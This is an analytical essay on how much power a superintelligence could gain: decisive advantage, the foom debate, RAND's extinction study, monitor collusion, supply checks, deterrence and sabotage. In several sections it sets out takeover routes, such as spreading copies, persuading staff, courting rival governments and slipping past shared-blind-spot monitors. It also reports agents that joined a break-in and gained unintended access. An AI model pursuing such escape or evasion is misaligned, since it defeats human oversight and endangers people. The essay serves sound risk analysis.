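Anyone trying to take control of a country only has to be stronger than whoever tries to stop them. A superintelligence would face governments, companies, ordinary people and other AI systems, all of which would be getting better tools as it grew. Its power over them would depend on how large its lead was and how long the lead lasted.

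### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage. An agent that made full use of it could become what he calls a *singleton*, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that can block any threat to its supremacy. A world government would also be a singleton if no country or movement could overthrow it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term *dominance doctrine* for the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain this advantage. Its supporters argue that once AI systems do most AI research, better systems will make faster progress, so any lead will widen. They expect the leader to then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that nobody else can match. Other researchers accept both claims but expect the AI system, not its makers, to end up in charge.

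A lead can widen even if the rival never slows down. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader after a fixed delay, and ability doubles at regular intervals. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time).

During a six-month delay, ability grows by a factor of 1.4 if it doubles every year, 64 if it doubles every month and about 67 million if it doubles every week. Nobody has a unit of ability that would give "64 times" an exact meaning, but a delay that hardly matters when ability grows slowly could be overwhelming when it grows fast.

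A rival that stole the leader's system would catch up almost immediately. If progress stopped at some ceiling, a rival six months behind would reach it six months after the leader. The leader would therefore have to secure a lasting advantage within those six months, for example by disarming its rivals. Much of that work would involve factories and physical tests, which take time even for a superintelligence.

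### Do innovations spread too fast?

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. MIRI later published the posts as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself very suddenly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries at once. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and linked text.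 But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them. He added that later innovations had spread more evenly than early ones. The ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every other form of life, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed this trend mainly to information leaks, since competitors can copy what they can see.

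Yudkowsky agreed with everything on Hanson's list of things that widen or narrow a lead, and added some of his own. He focused on how differently the competitors are designed, how much earlier wins help with later ones, and *recursivity*, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. He thought these factors explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't give the engineer a better brain, whereas an AI system that improves AI systems is improving the thing that does the work. He also pointed out that computing power is harder to share than a good idea, since an AI system that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AI systems out of them.

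Hanson has not changed his mind much. In a later passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he says the idea of a lone AI system improving itself in secret "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he would like to see examples of single, large innovations that made a big difference to AI performance. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to his reliance on past economic transitions, such as the one to farming. It argues that nobody would use those transitions to predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb, and that superintelligence may be more like the bomb than like farming.

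So far, AI has spread much as Hanson expected. By July 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the leaders, although Anthropic had predicted, in a fundraising document quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see possible early signs of Yudkowsky's feedback loop in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do. But trailing projects have coding agents too, so the loop has not yet favoured one project. Leaks may become less frequent, though, because a company that kept its best system for its own research instead of selling it would give competitors much less to copy.

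### Why a moderate lead may not be enough

A project or system could be ahead of everyone without being far enough ahead to win. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes this argument about systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as far more capable than that, so Grace's objections apply best to the systems that might come before it.

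Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people often compare an AI system with one person and then expect it to achieve what a whole society achieves. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time, working on it. Grace therefore would not expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to design even better weapons alone. She estimates that this expectation is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

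She allows an exception for tasks where the best individual sets the limit on what humanity can do. If no mathematician can solve a problem, humanity can't either, so the first AI system to solve it surpasses both the best mathematician and humanity as a whole.

Grace also thinks people would be stronger opponents than the usual comparison suggests. An independent AI system would have to beat people who had AI tools of their own. Employers might prefer a slightly worse worker they trusted. In some contests, improvements on one side would cancel those on the other, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

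Her strongest comparison is with corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet governments mostly keep them under control. The comparison is imperfect because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. A company staffed by copies of one AI system would have no such people.

The total amount of AI work may matter more than how capable any one system is. Grace writes that AI systems which together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the capacity to do the work of about 7 million people on tasks AI can do. That is 70 times the Manhattan Project's workforce but a small fraction of the world's, and nearly all of it goes to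 customers' requests. Grace's argument is therefore good when applied to a single system slightly more capable than people, but much weaker when applied to millions of systems with a common purpose.

### RAND's study of extinction

The most extreme way to defeat human opponents would be to kill them all. In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could do this. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining three dangers, nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would want to.

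The team set a very high bar, since a few thousand survivors might eventually rebuild the population. It reached a different conclusion for each danger:

- *Nuclear war*: probably not an extinction threat, even if an AI system fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.
- *Disease*: a plausible threat, but only if the system could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.
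- *Climate change*: not a threat if the system merely sped up ordinary warming. Deliberate production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if the system could hide it from international monitoring.

Vermeer says a system would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the relevant weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running without human support. He thinks somebody could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident.

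Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system wouldn't need to hurry, because if people had permanently lost control, it could kill the survivors at any time. This is a good objection to treating isolated survivors as a safeguard, but it assumes that the system has already taken control.

Extinction is also a poor measure of power. A conqueror usually wants living subjects, and a system that ruled people could make them run its power stations, so it would not need to survive without them. 12,000 warheads might not kill everyone, but a credible threat to use ten could make a government obey. The study suggests that causing extinction would be very difficult, but it doesn't show that gaining control would be equally difficult. A system seeking control would still need people's help or access to physical systems, and its opponents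 could try to block both.

### AI systems on the defenders' side

People could use other AI systems to help them oppose a superintelligence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears. Cheap, fast models could also read everything a more powerful system wrote, including its emails and stored memories, and report signs of a plot.

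Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep these agents loyal to people. The agents might cooperate with the superintelligence, or with one another, and leave people out. Kraus answers that controlling the agents' goals could be easier than the book claims, and that imperfect control might be enough to prevent large-scale collusion.

The number of monitors that would have to stay loyal depends on how independent they are. Suppose ten AI monitors watch a system, and each has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting a plot. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If all ten are copies with the same blind spot, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 30%. Monitors from different developers would therefore be more useful than many copies from one, and a plot among them would be harder to organise.

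Other AI systems could help contain a superintelligence or join it, and the Hugging Face break-in supports both possibilities. Defenders used AI to detect the attack, but hundreds of agents had joined it without being told to cooperate. Those agents shared a developer and were stuck on similar tasks, so systems from rival companies might not cooperate as readily. Wider deployment would give defenders more help, but it would also give a hostile system more potential recruits. If the most capable system improved so quickly that every monitor was far behind it, it might be able to hide a plot in work that no monitor understood.

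### Electricity, chips and staff

A superintelligence would depend on electricity, cooling and spare parts that people supply. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a single chip factory relies on suppliers in many countries. A superintelligence could not easily replace this network, and until it did, people could in principle stop it by refusing to work.

Rendall and colleagues call the idea that people could simply pull the plug a fallacy. They think a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet as easily as a computer virus, or persuade people to leave it running. The comparison with a virus overstates how easily an AI system could spread. A virus can run on an old laptop, whereas the largest models need racks of specialised chips, so they could hide in far fewer places. But a company that rents out such chips may not know what its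 customers run on them, and a power station's staff would have no reason to refuse to supply a data centre that looked like any other.

How quickly a supply cutoff takes effect also depends on what is cut off. A data centre that loses electricity stops once its reserves run out, but one that can't get new chips can run for years on those it has, which might be long enough for a fast-growing system to find another source.

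As AI spreads, people would find it harder to use this check even if the machines still depended on them. A country whose hospitals, payments and food deliveries ran on AI could not switch everything off without harming its own citizens. It might be able to switch off one hostile system, but only if it could tell that system from the rest and keep essential services running meanwhile. If robots learned to maintain power lines and make chips, AI would no longer depend on people for that work. Robots can't do it on a large scale today, so this is probably one of the strongest checks on an early superintelligence, though it would probably be among the weakest once a superintelligence was established.

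### Institutions that limit access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions can keep even very capable AI from becoming powerful. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that more capability will lead to more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the amount of power an AI gets as a choice, so they expect safety to come from institutions, incentives and regulation. For example, a bank that lets an AI system recommend loans, but not approve them, has given it very little power, however good its recommendations are.

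They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, which would give people time to learn from early accidents. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this wouldn't make AI similar to earlier technologies or guarantee that its effects stay gradual. We can learn little from the first few years of electric power about how to control a technology that can improve itself and make plans.

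Institutions limit power. An AI system cannot become a judge by writing better judgments, and a bank can require two employees to approve a large payment. But somebody has to enforce such rules when breaking them is profitable. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* mentions that companies' desire for profit and competition between the United States and China could speed up AI adoption.

The same pressures drive gradual disempowerment, and Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal is weakest against them. They are right to distinguish capability from power, but people can remove the barrier between the two without any AI system breaking it. The barrier would also be weaker if AI systems meant to check each other cooperated instead. For example, requiring one system to check another's payments offers little protection if both are working to get a payment through.

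### Nuclear deterrence

A state without a superintelligence might still deter a rival that has one, because nuclear weapons let it threaten to destroy an attacker even after losing a war. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks superintelligence would overcome this deterrent, because better sensors could find an enemy's weapons and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that such methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round.

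A disarming attack has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 hidden missile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all is about 82%. Small changes could therefore matter a great deal, such as the attacker getting slightly better at finding weapons or the defender adding a few decoys.

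The chances would not be independent, however, if one attack could disable every launcher. A superintelligence that broke into the system that sends launch orders would not need to find the missiles. Such systems are among the best-protected in the world, and nobody outside the governments that run them can say how well they would withstand a hacker far better than any human. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason to be uncertain about the outcome, but it is not evidence that the attack would succeed.

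Deterrence has a more basic gap. It works between states because each has cities and leaders the other can threaten. An AI system acting for itself might have no territory, and its copies could be running in the defender's own data centres. Nuclear weapons also don't prevent anyone from gaining money, friends or public office. If governments gave AI systems a role in detecting attacks or deciding how to respond, the deterrent would partly depend on the machines it was supposed to deter. Several countries have said they will keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed.

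### Threats of sabotage

States could also try to stop a superintelligence before anyone finished building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a balance modelled on nuclear deterrence, called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Under this balance, no country would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres.

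For the threat to work, a country must be able to see its rival's progress, damage the project enough to matter, and convince the rival that it would really do so. Rendall and colleagues find problems with each condition. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war over what looked like harmless research. They add that a state might still take the risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Other researchers are less worried. RAND describes an essay by its researchers that sets out six ways AI could lead to a major war and explains why it probably won't.

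*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from MIRI, calls a world that relies on threats of sabotage unacceptably dangerous. The threat would also weaken over time. If better algorithms let the same hardware do three times as much each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run that needs an enormous data centre today would need less than half a per cent of the hardware in five years. Rivals would then have many more buildings to find and fewer obvious targets. They would also depend on their own AI systems to search, and if those systems cooperated with each other, they could hide a project from both sides.

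A superintelligence that had escaped its makers could exploit the rivalry directly. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it could send copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to governments that had little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world. Cortés gained most of his army by helping people against an enemy they already had. A government that expected to lose to a stronger neighbour might accept a similar offer, even if it understood the danger, for fear that another government would accept first.

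## Would it be the most powerful agent in Earth's history?

A superintelligence that overcame every government would be more powerful than any state has been, but it might still change the planet less than some microbes did. By 2.7 billion years ago, cyanobacteria were probably using sunlight to split water, giving off oxygen as waste. At first, the oxygen reacted with other chemicals before it could build up. Then, around 2.45 billion years ago, it rose from a trace to roughly 1% of the atmosphere, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025). The rise was slow and uneven. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) describes large swings in oxygen that may have continued for hundreds of millions of years.

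Lenton, Pichler and Weisz (2016), in *Revolutions in energy input and material cycling*, describe the effects of the rise in oxygen. An ozone layer formed and blocked much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Methane, a greenhouse gas, became scarcer, which could help explain why ice spread to low latitudes. Living things that used oxygen could get about twelve times as much energy from the same food, which helped more complex cells to evolve. The oxygen probably also killed huge numbers of microbes that had no protection against it, though *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* describes the direct evidence of a mass extinction as scant.

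People have not yet changed the Earth as deeply as this. But cyanobacteria didn't choose any of it, and power requires choice.

### What makes something an agent?

An agent chooses its actions based on the results it expects. One test is whether it would act differently if its actions had different results. Some cyanobacteria move towards light, so each may count as a very simple agent within its own drop of water. But they would have released oxygen whether it formed an ozone layer or poisoned everything in the sea.

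Humanity as a whole passes this test only occasionally. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined the agreement, and the layer is recovering. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent dangerous changes to the climate, but carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. Lenton and colleagues report that carbon dioxide makes up about 80% by weight of everything industrial economies discard. People have changed the atmosphere much as cyanobacteria did, as an unintended effect of releasing a waste gas.

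A state is much closer to being a single agent, because it has a government that makes decisions and officials who carry them out, but it commands far less than humanity does. The United States federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, roughly 6% of world output, and existing laws fix most of that spending.

A dictator may control more of a state's resources and still not get the intended result. In the late 1950s Mao Zedong ruled more than a fifth of the world's people and ordered them to produce far more steel and grain. Much of the steel was useless, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Mao changed China enormously but had much less power to bring about the changes he wanted.

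Whether a superintelligence would be the most powerful agent in Earth's history depends on what counts as an agent. If an agent must be able to reliably make a decision and act on it, the most powerful so far is a state or its ruler. If humanity counts as one agent, it is many times more powerful than that. The requirement to reliably decide and act also applies to AI, so millions of copies with different goals would not count as one agent.

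### Mass, buildings and land

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each group of living things contains.

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| Archaea (microbes that resemble bacteria) | 7 |
| Protists (mostly single-celled, such as amoebas) | 4 |
| All animals | 2 |
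| – Fish | 0.7 |
| – Livestock | 0.1 |
| – Humans | 0.06 |
| – Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| All life | 550 |

Some of these figures are rough, and the one for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten. Humans make up only about 0.01% of the total, roughly as much as the world's termites or a single species of Antarctic krill, so body mass is a bad measure of power.

Human influence is easier to see in its effects on other species. People and their livestock now outweigh wild mammals more than twentyfold. Bar-On and colleagues also estimate that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was before large animals began going extinct around 50,000 years ago, and that plant mass has roughly halved since civilisation began. The prehistoric figure for mammals is very uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises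 people who cite the comparison for largely ignoring this. If there were more wild mammals then than Bar-On and colleagues assumed, the decline was even steeper.

Things people have made now probably weigh more than everything alive. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimate the dry weight of living things at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. In 1900, the buildings, roads, machines and other objects in use weighed only 3% as much. Their weight has since doubled about every 20 years, and it overtook that of living things in 2020, give or take six years. If the water in living things is counted, human-made objects overtake them around 2037. Most of the human-made mass is concrete and gravel, but plastic also weighs twice as much as all animals.

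People also take a large share of what grows. According to *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025), land plants would produce about 62 billion tonnes of carbon a year if nobody used the land. In 2020 people harvested about 17% of that amount or destroyed it during harvest, and prevented another 2% from growing by replacing natural vegetation with farms, pastures and towns. The combined share was 68% on cropland, 36% in Europe and 14% in North America.

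*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) compares movement instead, measured as mass times distance travelled. On this measure, the world's passenger vehicles alone move about as much as all living things do.

These figures describe the combined effect of billions of people, most of whom were building a house or growing food. No government could have ordered a trillion tonnes of construction, and none could quickly reverse it. A superintelligence that could direct a tenth of this activity towards one goal would have a kind of power that humanity lacks.

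### Energy

We can roughly compare microbes, people and machines by their energy use. Lenton and colleagues estimate that plants and microbes store about 3,900 × 10^18 joules a year through photosynthesis, slightly more than half of it on land. That is an average of about 124 terawatts (trillion watts). People use about 20 terawatts, not counting food.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks the electricity used by data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI and most other online services. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Dividing by the number of hours in a year gives their average power:

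485 TWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 0.055 TW, or 55 gigawatts.

| Energy flow | Average power (TW) | Compared with human use |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 | 8,700 times |
| Photosynthesis | 124 | 6 times |
| Human energy use | 20 | – |
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 | 0.3% |

The last figure overstates AI's share, because many data centres do other work, such as storing files. But it leaves out the energy that fuel-burning power stations lose as heat, which is more than half the energy in their fuel. Counting that loss might double the share.

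Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for all electricity use, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. If their use kept doubling every five years, it would not reach 20 TW until the late 2060s. If it doubled every year, as Binder estimates a fully automated economy could, it would reach 20 TW in eight and a half years.

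AI is still tiny by this measure, but energy is a poor measure of control. If the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads have an average yield of 200 kilotons, exploding all of them would release about 10^19 joules, as much energy as people use in six days. No country has exploded one in war since 1945, so they have added almost nothing to the world's energy use since then, but they have greatly affected which wars governments are willing to risk. A president, whose brain runs on about 20 watts, can order a launch with a short coded message.

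People who handle a lot of energy may have little power. The crew of a large power station manages a gigawatt but doesn't decide what anyone does with it. An AI system, by contrast, could direct far more energy than it used. If it controlled a country's electricity grid, it could decide which cities had light and which factories ran while using only a few racks of computers.

Whether a superintelligence would be the most powerful agent in Earth's history depends on what "most powerful" means. It could mean having more power than any person or state has held, having more power than the rest of humanity combined, or affecting the planet more than any form of life has. Measurements of mass or energy can't settle the question.

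### More power than any person or state

Around 1920 the British Empire included about a quarter of the world's land and people, though London governed much of it loosely. In the late 1940s the United States had roughly half of the world's manufacturing and the only nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would be the most powerful agent in Earth's history only if it could bring about more of what it chose than either could.

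A superintelligence would probably need many copies of itself to be the most powerful agent in Earth's history. If a system worked ten times as fast as 30,000 experts, which is about the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, it would do the work of 300,000. The United States government employs about two million civilians and 1.3 million people in its armed forces. A dozen copies of the system could do as much work as all of them, and probably do much of it better.

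But good work alone would not give it the officials' authority, so it would also need to control property, weapons or people who have that authority. It might do this by taking over an institution or by becoming an adviser whose recommendations several governments always follow. It would not have to defeat the rest of the world, since Britain never did.

The premise most in doubt here is that a large enough advantage in intelligence would outweigh a weak starting position. Few people doubt that a system with both superhuman planning and the resources of a major state would be more powerful than any state before it. But if a government supplied those resources and kept control of the system, the government would be the most powerful agent in history.

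### More power than the rest of humanity combined

An agent with this much power could get its way even if everyone else joined together to stop it. No state has come close to that. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but by the end of that time it had fewer than 200 and had not stopped the Soviet Union from building its own. It did not try to stop the Soviets by force, and many of its planners doubted that bombing alone would win a war against them.

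To pass this threshold, a superintelligence would need electricity, chips and repairs that people could not cut off. It would also need defences against many kinds of attack at once, or some way to deter every attack. Half of humanity's energy use is 10 TW, about 180 times what all data centres use now. A superintelligence might need much less than that if it had weapons nobody could counter, and even more might not be enough if its power stations were easy to destroy.

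This is a stricter requirement than taking control of the world, because people are rarely united. Cortés could not have beaten all the peoples of Mexico together, but he didn't need to. A superintelligence could similarly take control with much less than half of the world's total power if its opponents stayed divided or noticed too late.

The answer also depends on whether "the rest of humanity" includes the AI systems that people control. If it does not, a superintelligence would face opponents with the tools of about 2020, and its chances would look good. In reality, people would have AI systems nearly as capable as the leading project's, unless that project had got far ahead. If there were two equally capable superintelligences, one of them on humanity's side, neither could be more powerful than everyone else combined. So the most doubtful premise is that no opponent would stop a superintelligence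 from becoming the most powerful agent.

### More effect on the planet than any form of life

This threshold measures effect, so a system could have the power to pass it and choose not to, or could pass it by accident, as cyanobacteria did. We have no common scale for comparing an ozone layer with a city, so it is easier to pick one thing cyanobacteria did and ask what matching it would require.

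Enough oxygen to make up 1% of today's atmosphere by volume would weigh about 57 trillion tonnes. Producing it by splitting water would take roughly 10^24 joules, even with perfectly efficient equipment. At 20 TW, humanity's rate of energy use, that would take about 1,600 years. At sixty times that rate, 1,200 TW, it would take 27 years. Some of the oxygen would react with rocks and gases, as it did when oxygen first built up in the atmosphere, so the energy needed would be higher.

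Six doublings of present energy use would bring it to about 1,200 TW, and sunlight could supply more than a hundred times that. Energy use on this scale could change the climate even without burning fossil fuels. If nuclear power stations supplied the energy, nearly all of it would end up as heat unless it was stored in chemical form. Spread over the Earth's surface, that heat would come to about 2.4 watts per square metre, not far below the present warming effect of all the gases and other pollution that people have added to the air.

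Some ways of changing a planet take fewer resources. People have raised carbon dioxide from about 0.028% of the atmosphere to 0.043%, and even this small change has warmed the whole Earth. Cyanobacteria changed the planet without factories, because each cell could make another from water, air and a few nutrients. Land plants also spread by reproducing, starting about 470 million years ago, and Lenton and colleagues estimate that they roughly doubled the total growth of life on Earth. A superintelligence that designed an organism or machine able to spread like this could start with very little, though it might lose control of what it had made.

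The main doubt about this threshold is whether physical limits would get in the way. There is enough sunlight, and no known law of physics forbids an effect this large. But an industry would have to double in size many times without running short of materials or overheating its surroundings, and the alternative requires an invention that nobody knows how to make. A superintelligence would also presumably want to finish in less time than the hundreds of millions of years that oxygen from cyanobacteria had to build up.

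## Can its power be predicted or bounded in advance?

No superintelligence exists, so any estimate of its power is a prediction. People often can't foresee what a more intelligent agent will do, though they can sometimes foresee that it will succeed. This combination is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. According to the entry on the term in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

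### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers couldn't always predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves.

Arbital explains the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, a spectator estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The spectator therefore makes the same forecast for each program's next move, but a very different forecast for how the game will end. If Deep Blue makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that the spectator missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

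Someone who can't follow a chess game can still test the belief that one player is better. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he plays too badly to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster, and he would guess the same next move for both. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can still predict that Kasparov will win.

Very simple games involve no Vingean uncertainty. People already know the best way to play noughts and crosses, so no program can surprise them with a better one. Surprising moves also don't prove ability. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system might be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

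Yudkowsky and Soares apply the chess argument to a conflict between people and a superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers, they distinguish "hard calls", such as predicting which strategy the system would use, from "easy calls", such as predicting who would win. *Yudkowsky and Soares’ Book Is Empty* objects that chess has a specific goal, while activities such as scientific discovery often have no clear goal, method or dataset.

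The comparison also leaves out the handicap. People expect Stockfish to beat any human because they know its record in games with equal pieces. Nobody could have worked out from Leela's ordinary rating how much extra material Joel Benjamin would need to compete with it, so Kaufman had to run the matches to find out. A superintelligence would start with a much larger handicap, and nobody has comparable results for it.

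### Methods that nobody knows about

Yudkowsky and Soares also make the stronger claim that a superintelligence would use methods its opponents don't know are possible. Kraus quotes their comparison to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The regiment might prepare for faster horses or more accurate muskets, but it would have no reason to prepare for guided missiles.

The online article *strong uncontainability* defines an agent as *strongly uncontainable* if its plans can depend on facts so unfamiliar that people wouldn't expect the plans to work even after hearing them in full. For example, someone from the tenth century who wanted to cool a house might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but would never suggest an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to work, because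 they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature.

The main argument for expecting a superintelligence to do things we can't predict is that people have done so before. People in the twentieth century did things that people in the tenth couldn't have predicted, with the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know every useful law of nature. The main argument against is that people understand some subjects well enough to rule things out. For example, chemists know that no mixture of ordinary chemicals can turn lead into gold.

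That example also shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. In 2025 physicists at CERN reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei in their particle accelerator had produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold. The chemists were right that chemical reactions can't turn lead into gold, but there was another route that no alchemist could have imagined.

Powerful methods very likely remain undiscovered, but it is much less certain that a superintelligence would find a decisive one before anyone stopped it. The modern army in the cavalry example already has its missiles, which took many thousands of people and nearly two centuries of science and industry to develop. The army would also struggle in 1825 once it ran out of fuel. The example therefore shows what unknown methods can do for someone who has them, but not how quickly a newcomer could develop them.

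The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* compares people facing a superintelligence to small children facing their parents. A five-year-old who lies to one parent about what the other said may not realise that parents can text each other. The reviewer expects human plans to trap a superintelligence to fail in the same way, because people wouldn't know which details gave them away. The comparison describes being outwitted well, but parents also own the house, control the money and are much stronger than their children, so it can't separate the effect of better planning from the effect of a better position.

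### Is the claim testable?

A claim that a superintelligence would win by some unknown method is hard to disprove. If a critic explains why one method wouldn't work, a defender can always answer that the system would find another.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about earlier systems. It says Yudkowsky and Soares's whole approach resembles theology. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

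Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim about what AI systems would want. They disagree less with the claim about power, and accept that people genetically engineered for intelligence over many generations could easily defeat everyone else. But they reject the idea that AI would jump suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when people could observe problems and correct them.

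Yudkowsky and Soares also use their distinction between easy and hard calls to answer the charge that they can't say how people would lose. They think a few basic principles settle the outcome, even if the details are unknowable. This is a legitimate way to predict things, just as an engineer can be sure that an overloaded bridge will collapse without knowing which bolt will break first. But engineers trust their principles because they have tested them on many bridges, and nobody has tested how much power extra intelligence brings at the level of a superintelligence.

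Agreement among AI safety advocates can't replace such tests. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that they still widely agree that a superintelligence would be capable of world domination, but people who doubt this are less likely to become AI safety advocates.

The middle stage could provide evidence. The claim becomes more plausible if AI systems keep gaining access or influence that nobody meant to give them as they become more capable, and less plausible if they become far more capable without this happening. The Hugging Face break-in is one piece of evidence for the claim, though a weak one, because the agents lost their access within days.

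### What the proofs rule out

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, proves that no procedure can examine any program and its input and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people. The proof uses Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

Suppose that somebody did have a perfect harm checker. Take any program *T* that is harmless in itself, and write a new program with two steps:

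1. Run *T*.
2. If *T* stops, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm if *T* stops and no harm if *T* runs forever. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to determine whether *T* stops. Since no procedure can determine this for every program, no perfect harm checker can exist.

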